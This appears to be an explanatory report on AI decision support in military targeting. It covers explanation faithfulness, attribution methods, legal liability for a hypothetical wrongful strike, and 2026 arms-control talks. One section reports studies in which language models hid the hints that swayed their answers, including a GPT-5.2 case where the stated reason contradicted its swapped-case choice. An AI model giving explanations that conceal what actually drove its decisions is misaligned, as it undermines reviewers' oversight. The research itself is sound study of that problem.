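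If a model's runs can't be repeated exactly, a reviewer has to run each version of the input many times. *Thought Branches* (2025) recommends this kind of resampling for studying how a hint shifts a model's answers. Suppose a model calls a vehicle a launcher in 70 of 100 runs with a certain report and in 55 of 100 without it. The report raised the chance of that answer by about 15 percentage points, though with so few runs the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 28. The reviewer still couldn't establish that the report caused the one answer the officer saw, because the model often said "launcher" without it.

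A full replay also has to cover the whole chain, from the image classifier through the fusion software to the written brief. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that decision-support systems need transparency in each layer and in how the layers combine, and calls this highly challenging. A classifier's error may have no effect if data from other sensors outweighs it, or it may be decisive if the brief mentions only the classifier's output.

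### Whether a language model's explanation matches its answer

An officer can ask a language model why it flagged a building, but the reply may be fluent, relevant and wrong about why the model flagged it. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what influenced the model, so an explanation can be unfaithful even when every fact in it is true.

One way to test this is to plant a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Earlier research found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

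The models Young tested write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often see only the answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
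| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A unit that kept only the finished brief in its audit trail would therefore lose much of the evidence. Units should also save the reasoning text, if the supplier provides it.

The figures depend partly on how researchers count. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that didn't influence it.

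Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The researchers asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the decisions on 7,000 slightly altered cases, with and without the explanations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

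Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those of other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that the model has some information about itself that other models lack.

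But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the altered case wrong. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women. Its stated reason was a preference for not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The average gain on such moral dilemmas was only 6%, compared with 43% on a diabetes task, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use explanations to review decisions about force.

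Training can make a model's explanations more faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and rewarded two small models for mentioning those words only when they changed the decision. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as high as 0.664. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but only weakly, if at all, to a different kind of insertion, so a model trained to disclose one kind of influence may still fail to mention others.

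In an investigation, a model's explanation is most useful as a claim to test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) prompted models for a change to the input that would reverse their answer, then made the change and checked whether the answer reversed. A reviewer could do the same with a brief. If the explanation is that the model would not have labeled a compound a depot without the trucks outside, the reviewer can remove the trucks from the report and rerun the model several times.

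### What an operator could see live

Some of these methods are fast enough to run before a decision:

| Method | Extra work for each recommendation | When it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a formula | Almost none | Live |
| Removing one source at a time | One run per source | Live with a few sources |
| Shapley values | One run per combination of sources | Live with two or three sources, otherwise later |
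| Gradients | One backward pass | Live, if engineers have tested them on that classifier |
| Swapping the background | New images and several runs | Later |
| Resampling a language model | Dozens or hundreds of runs | Later |
| A language model's own explanation | A few more sentences | Live, but testing it has to wait |

*ReSPEC* (2026) shows that live attribution is possible. Its system uses gradients to calculate how much each sensor contributed to each detected object, then passes the scores to software that reconfigures the sensors as conditions change. A misleading score could do more harm if shown to an officer deciding on one strike, because she can't learn from mistakes over many frames as this kind of software can.

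A simpler display would show how the recommendation depends on its sources. It should give the probabilities, such as "80% with both sources, 40% with either alone, 10% with neither", rather than a message such as "still recommended if either source is removed". On the same evidence, that message would appear with the 35% threshold but not with the 50% one, so the less cautious setting would look more robust. The probabilities fit on one line, though an operator with three seconds to stop a drone might not have time to read them.

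## Who answers for a wrongful attack

Suppose the vehicle in the provenance example was a farmer's truck. The command post's software displayed an 80% chance, instead of 40%, that the truck was hostile because it counted one drone image twice. An analyst confirmed the label, a commander approved a strike, and the missile killed the farmer and his two sons. Two minutes later, the partner headquarters announced that its report was only a copy.

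At least seven parties could have to answer for these deaths:

| Party | Duty | Mental state needed for liability | Forum | Key evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | Check the target and follow the rules of engagement | Intent for most war crimes, negligence for dereliction of duty | Court-martial or a superior's reprimand | What her screen showed, and her training |
| Approving commander | Verify the target and weigh the expected civilian harm | The same | Court-martial or removal from command | The target file and the questions the commander asked |
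| Superior | Prevent and punish subordinates' crimes | Knew or should have known of the crimes | Court-martial, or occasionally an international court | Warnings received, and the response |
| People who set thresholds and maintain databases | Follow service rules on data and settings | Negligence, if they had a defined duty | Military or workplace discipline | Change records and overdue reviews |
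| Procuring authority | Test the system and review its legality | Usually negligence, for discipline | Inspectors general and Congress | Test results, waivers, legal opinions |
| Vendor | Deliver what the contract requires and disclose known dangers | None for breach of contract, knowledge or recklessness for false claims | The contracting office or a federal court | Specifications, defect reports, internal messages |
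| State | Obey the law of war and repair breaches | Depends on the rule broken | Other governments, or an international court with consent | The effects of the strike and the intelligence available |

The United States has not joined two of the main treaties behind these duties, but similar rules reach its forces by other routes:

| Rule | US position on the treaty | Route by which the rule applies |
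|---|---|---|
| Verifying targets (Additional Protocol I, Article 57) | Signed in 1977, never ratified | Customary law as Washington interprets it, and the Pentagon's law of war manual |
| Reviewing new weapons (Additional Protocol I, Article 36) | The same | Pentagon policy since 1974; lawyers dispute whether custom also requires it |
| Command responsibility (Rome Statute, Article 28) | Signed in 2000; in 2002 it announced that it would not join | Customary law and a 1946 Supreme Court case |
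| State responsibility | No general treaty exists | Customary law, and the 1907 Hague Convention on land war, which the US ratified |

Customary law consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. It binds states that never signed a treaty containing the same rules, though they often disagree about its details.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 covers those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

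In the farmer's case, calling the partner headquarters to ask where its report came from might have taken two minutes. If the truck was driving along an empty road, the commander could have waited. If soldiers nearby were under mortar fire and believed the fire came from the truck, a court would probably accept that nobody had time to call.

Courts judge such decisions on the information reasonably available at the time. This principle comes partly from a 1948 trial at Nuremberg, where judges acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly but honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. But "available" can include information that nobody requested. The partner's records showed that the second report was a copy, and the case against the command post is stronger if its software could have retrieved those records in a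 second.

Article 57 hardly applies to the engineer who connected the relay and introduced the error, because the engineer neither planned nor decided upon the attack. It applies most directly to the people who did, and they had little chance of noticing the error.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect people in armed conflict, also says that attackers should consider all the information reasonably available, including a decision-support system's output. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes someone who attacks solely on the basis of that output as a rubber stamp. A commander who saw only "80%, two sources" would have trouble meeting the ICRC's standard, even though the display looked like corroboration.

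### Why an honest mistake is seldom a war crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the mental state the crime requires. A commander who really believed the farmer's truck was a military vehicle did not intend to attack civilians.

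The outcome could change with what the commander knew:

- If he believed the 80% figure, he almost certainly committed no war crime, even if he was careless.
- If he had learned that the true figure was 40% and fired anyway, lawyers would disagree. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its *Galić* case that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. ICC judges have generally read the Rome Statute more strictly.
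- If he knew that the truck belonged to a farmer who was taking no part in the fighting, and aimed at it anyway, he committed a war crime.

A prosecutor has to prove what was in the commander's mind, which a log can't show. Machine support can also strengthen an honest defence, since a defendant can point to a number the system produced and say he believed it.

American practice follows the same distinction. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. The military's investigation found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but concluded that these were not war crimes because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments such as reprimands and removal from command, but none faced criminal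 charges.

Dereliction of duty, an offence under the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, requires only negligence. The analyst could be guilty of it if her orders required her to check the origin of each source and she didn't. Without such an order, or training that made the duty clear, the charge would be hard to prove. Writing down who must check for shared sources would therefore help prevent wrongful attacks and establish the duty in any later case.

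Requiring intent makes sense because soldiers have to act on incomplete information, and few people would accept the job if every reasonable error could lead to prison. But the rule also favours organisations that avoid finding out how often their systems are wrong, because a commander who never sees the error rate can honestly say that he trusted the software.

### When superiors answer for subordinates

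Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

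Article 28 of the Rome Statute holds a commander responsible only for crimes committed by subordinates. It seems to fit a general who ignored warnings about duplicate reports, but if the analyst and the approving commander made an honest mistake, he has no crime to answer for under it. The software can't have committed the crime either, because it isn't a person who can form an intent.

The US Supreme Court accepted a form of command responsibility in 1946, when it let the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita stand. The Uniform Code of Military Justice has no separate offence called command responsibility, so a prosecutor would have to show that an American general took part in the crime or neglected his own duties.

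The ICC can claim jurisdiction over Americans for crimes on the territory of a member state, though the United States rejects this. Iran is not a member, so the court would have jurisdiction over an attack there, such as the Minab school strike, only if Iran accepted it or the UN Security Council referred the case. The United States could veto a referral.

### Reviewing the software before anyone uses it

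Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review is meant to find legal problems before deployment. A state that fails to do it breaches Article 36, but that failure alone doesn't make the responsible official criminally liable.

It is less settled whether the review covers software that only advises. The ICRC wants states to include decision-support systems that form part of a weapon system or of the way forces will use one, which would plainly cover Maven. Lawyers would then examine how users behave as well as how the code works, and repeat the review after any change that alters the system's function or effects. In the farmer's case, a reviewer could have checked in minutes whether the fusion software recognised relayed reports by testing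 it with one duplicated feed.

But suppose the partner connected its relay a year after the review. Only the inputs to the command post's software would have changed, so a procurement office might see no modification to review, even though the relay had turned 40% into 80%. To catch this, the review would have to define which kinds of feed the software may accept, and someone would need the authority to refuse the rest.

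The people who set thresholds or maintain databases are in a similar position. The officer responsible for a wrong weight or an outdated entry may have changed jobs years before the strike. Unless a regulation gave that officer a specific duty, the most likely consequence is a change in procedure.

### What the state owes

The state is the easiest party to identify. Under customary law, it answers for what its armed forces do in their official capacity, and the 1907 Hague Convention makes a party to a war responsible for all acts of its forces. The farmer's family would not have to prove which officer made the decisive mistake.

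To hold a state responsible for a wrongful attack, claimants must show that it broke a rule. Some lawyers think attacking a civilian breaks the rule of distinction whatever the attacker believed. Others think a reasonable mistake is no breach, but they would still find one if the forces skipped a feasible check, so the disagreement matters most when everyone was careful. If a state's own forces agreed to share data and chose how, the state could not easily defend itself by saying that one headquarters did not know what its partner knew.

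If the partner belonged to another state, that state might share responsibility. General rules on assistance usually require the helping state to know the circumstances of the wrongful act, so accidentally dropping an identifier from a message would probably not be enough.

Finding a court to hear a claim is harder, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, often through an earlier treaty. Iran sued the United States there in 1989 over Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. One of the treaties Iran relied on has since ended, because the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

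US law generally bars foreigners from suing the government over combat operations. Commanders can offer condolence payments, but these are voluntary and don't require anyone to explain what happened.

### How the vendor is protected

A company that sells targeting software answers mainly to its customer, the government. If the software doesn't meet the contract, the government can demand repairs, withhold payment or end the agreement. If the company knowingly or recklessly made false claims about performance to get paid, the government can sue under the False Claims Act. A family bereaved by a wrongful attack has much less chance of winning a case against the company.

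#### The government contractor defence

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court limited lawsuits over defective military equipment. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

This defence suits custom-built hardware better than commercial software. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number, and said the government then has no significant interest in how the escape hatch opens. The Army buys Lattice under a framework for commercial products, and Anduril updates it continuously. If no official saw the rule for combining reports, Anduril could struggle to show that the government had approved it. The defence would be stronger if the Army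 had written the rule, or had tested and accepted it.

#### Immunity for combat

Manufacturers have a second defence, which applies regardless of who designed which part of the system. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. It reasoned that combatants owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against in an authorised operation, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly.

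That precedent closely resembles the farmer's case. American courts have disagreed about how far the immunity extends to contractors, especially those accused of breaking the military's instructions. To overcome it, a family would need evidence, and the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The government would likely make that request for both the fusion software and the log of the strike.

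#### Contract terms

The terms of the Army's main agreements with Anduril and Palantir are largely unpublished, but Anduril's April 2025 licence for the Lattice developer kit is public and shows how the company divides risk with outside programmers. Anduril provides the kit "as is", accepts no liability for damages and forbids reverse engineering. Developers must cover Anduril's losses and legal costs from claims arising from their use of the kit.

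Suppose a small firm used this kit to write the relay that dropped the identifier. If the farmer's family sued Anduril, the licence would let Anduril try to recover its costs from the small firm. The family never agreed to the licence, so it wouldn't limit their claim. These terms are common in software licences. The document excludes services that Anduril provides under separate written agreements, so readers can learn little from it about what Anduril owes the Army.

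The licence also allows Anduril to collect the kit's version number and data on which services developers use. Those records might help an investigator find out which version of the relay was running. The ban on reverse engineering could discourage an outside expert from establishing this independently.

After the Minab strike, Palantir maintained that it was not responsible for the data in Maven. That position is reasonable for a wrong database entry but less reasonable for double counting, because both reports could be accurate copies of what the classifier published, and the error came from how the software combined them. The vendor's share of responsibility would then depend on what it had promised and tested, and on whether it had warned the Army that the software treated every feed as independent.

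The vendor's staff are unlikely to face criminal liability. The ICC tries individuals, not companies, and under the Rome Statute a person is liable for assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* encourages companies to assess how armed forces might use their products. It adds that company infrastructure can lose its protection from attack if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

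### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think gaps in statutes are only part of the problem. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. A machine that learns while in use may act on rules that neither its manufacturer nor its operator chose or could predict. Matthias concluded that society must then either give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

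Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they disclosed the machine's limits and can't control what it later learns, or the commander if the weapon really chose its own targets. The machine can't be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

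#### Whether anyone could have predicted the error

The software in the farmer's case applied a fixed formula and did not learn, so anyone who read the formula could predict the effect of a duplicate. Matthias's conditions are met, and the people who wrote and approved the formula can be blamed.

A neural network that fuses the reports would be a better case for him, because nobody could tell from its code how it would treat duplicates. But an engineer would know that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs and that military networks relay messages, so she could foresee this kind of failure, if not this particular one. Negligence law usually requires no more than that. It seems a fair moral test too, since we would blame a builder who skipped a crane's inspection even if he couldn't have known which bolt would break.

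If engineers tested the network thoroughly, including with duplicates, and it still failed in a way that no one had reason to expect, nobody may be to blame. The same is true of a missile whose fin breaks after a careful inspection. Such cases do leave a gap in accountability, but learning machines didn't create it, and good testing makes it smaller.

#### Whether anyone was in control

Sparrow's argument about the commander depends on a weapon that chooses its own targets. In this case the analyst and the commander had control, because either could have refused, but they didn't know that the two sources were one. Punishing them would be unfair for a reason close to Sparrow's, even though a person made every decision, so requiring human approval doesn't remove the problem he described.

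His treatment of programmers is more useful here. He would excuse those who had disclosed the risk, and an investigator could settle whether they did by reading the manuals and test reports. If the vendor warned that the software assumed independent feeds, the officials who connected a relay anyway accepted the danger, but if it gave no warning, the vendor has more to answer for.

#### Whether blame falls on the nearest person

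In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators with little real control take the blame when automated systems fail, which protects the reputation of the technology. She compares these operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

In the farmer's case, a reviewer without a provenance graph could easily blame the analyst and investigate no further. The log shows that she had the file open for 12 seconds, and her name is on the confirmation, but nobody's name is attached to the relay or the formula.

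The military record supports Elish only in part. Kunduz partly fits, although a general was among those disciplined. Nobody was punished for the Vincennes or Kabul strikes, and no one has publicly answered for Minab. In military cases, blame more often seems to be spread across so many people that no one is held responsible. Armed forces may protect their operators more than airlines or power companies do, partly because blaming a junior analyst invites questions about who trained her and who approved the system.

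#### Whether the commander remains responsible

Others deny that there is a responsibility gap. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that military hierarchies already distribute responsibility among the people who design, order and supervise an operation. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders can have the relevant control over harm that an autonomous weapon causes, because they decide whether to deploy it. On this view, a commander who relies on a system takes responsibility for its foreseeable errors, much as he would for those of an inexperienced lieutenant.

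This argument works well if the commander knew of the weakness and had an alternative. Suppose he had read a warning about relayed reports and could have sent a drone to look at the truck, but chose speed instead. He should then answer for that decision. The argument works badly if his headquarters issued him the software, hid where its reports came from and gave him no other picture of the area. Although he chose to strike, he had no real choice of system, so the same argument points to the officials who chose it.

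Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for both culpability and answerability. *Culpability* means deserving blame, which requires some fault. *Answerability* means having to explain what happened and put things right, and it doesn't require fault. The head of a hospital, for example, may have to explain a death that she could not have prevented. In the farmer's case, there may be little culpability because several people each made a small and understandable mistake, but someone may still be answerable.

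An army could close most of that gap in accountability by naming the responsible officials in advance. One would answer for which feeds enter the fusion software, another for the thresholds and a third for the target database. Elish's warning applies here, since naming someone without real power would only create a new scapegoat. The official in charge of feeds must be able to disconnect one even when a commander wants to keep it. A successor must also take over when that official leaves, because errors can remain in the system after the assignment ends.

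Compensation can also be separated from blame. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody committed a crime. A rule that also covered decision-support systems would have compensated the farmer's relatives without a trial of the analyst. It would also give the state a financial reason to test for double counting. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because states would have to agree to a body that could order them to pay.

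### International negotiations in 2026

The longest-running talks are about autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, including the United States, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In September, a group of government experts finished three years of work on the possible elements of an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. The final text affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it, and it no longer refers to explainability and traceability. An investigator would need both properties to discover that two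 reports came from one image. The ICRC had urged the group to adopt all the elements in the earlier draft.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations at once. The experts can still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The new mandate goes further than the earlier one to discuss elements, but the consensus rule will apply to whatever the group produces.

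In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly can't impose a treaty, but it could provide a forum where no single state has a veto. If the main military powers refused to join the resulting treaty, its rules would have limited direct effect on them.

#### Whether the rules would cover decision support

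Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover the strike on the farmer, because a person approved it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes decision-support systems from its scope, but insists that people cannot delegate judging whether an attack is lawful to machines.

The ICRC's position on decision support comes from its April 2025 submission to the UN. It accepts that commanders may use such tools and that careful use could reduce civilian harm, for example by alerting forces to the presence of civilians. But the tools must support human judgement and not displace it. The detailed recommendations include:

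- interfaces that let users challenge an output, and understand how the system weighted its data and how current the data is
- testing under realistic conditions, with civilians present and an enemy trying to deceive the system
- new tests when the system's function or intended use changes, and a record of what the tests did not cover
- limiting each system to the tasks for which developers have tested it and lawyers have reviewed it
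- a ban on feeding target recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously

The submission also warns that when several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can cascade through the process. The duplicate report fits this description. The recommendations are not binding, and an interface that listed two sources with equal weights might seem to satisfy the first recommendation while hiding that the two were the same source.

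Some groups want to go further. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until new rules exist. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could gradually weaken as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues similarly that proportionality requires a qualitative judgement that a model can't reduce to a calculation. A halt would have prevented the software's error in the farmer's case, but it would also remove tools that might catch human errors. There is too little public evidence to compare these two effects.

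States have only begun to discuss this wider category. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with the United States opposed, to hold informal exchanges on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The first took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, says the exchanges could lead to a permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult.

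A separate conference in A Coruña, Spain, recommended that governments document decision-making so that accountability for automated weapons remains traceable. This was the recommendation closest to an audit requirement, but Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states represented signed.

### Civilian-harm oversight in the United States

No international body can demand the records, so accountability for a strike like the one on the farmer would depend on American institutions. In 2022 the Pentagon created a programme for this, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. It placed advisers in regional commands and set up a centre to collect data on strikes and share the lessons.

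ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that in early 2025 Hegseth gave senior commanders three options for the civilian protection programme: cut 65% of the staff, keep a small office in Washington, or abolish it. Nine chose the first, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command wanted to keep its full staff of 16 and warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth later cut most of the programme's posts, going far beyond what the commanders had advised.

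The central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, went from 40 employees to nine, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, which draws on reporting by The Intercept. The remaining staff said they were not allowed to investigate incidents such as the Minab strike. In the original report, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) also found that the Pentagon had scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Losing the database could matter as much as losing the staff, because reviewers need many cases to notice recurring kinds of error.

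A defence official told The Intercept that Maven offered a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Maven might help prevent some mistakes if it displayed current data on schools and clinics. But it can't replace an independent reviewer, because the reviewer may need to examine Maven's own sources and settings.

Congress still receives an annual report on civilian casualties. The latest acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians in 2025 but left out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). ProPublica gives the same figure for the Yemen campaign alone, so the official count seems to include no civilian deaths from the 2025 strikes in Somalia. A yearly total can prompt Congress to ask questions, but it doesn't show how any one target was misidentified.

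The United States has also stepped back from the international group on civilian harm that it founded with the Netherlands in 2023. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reported that it sent no delegation to the group's meeting at NATO headquarters in September 2026. The Pentagon says it remains committed to its civilian-harm responsibilities, and officials told ProPublica that it may soon revive part of the programme. A revived office could investigate a case like the farmer's only if it regained the authority to open incidents and had access to the command post's logs, including the records of where the second report came from.
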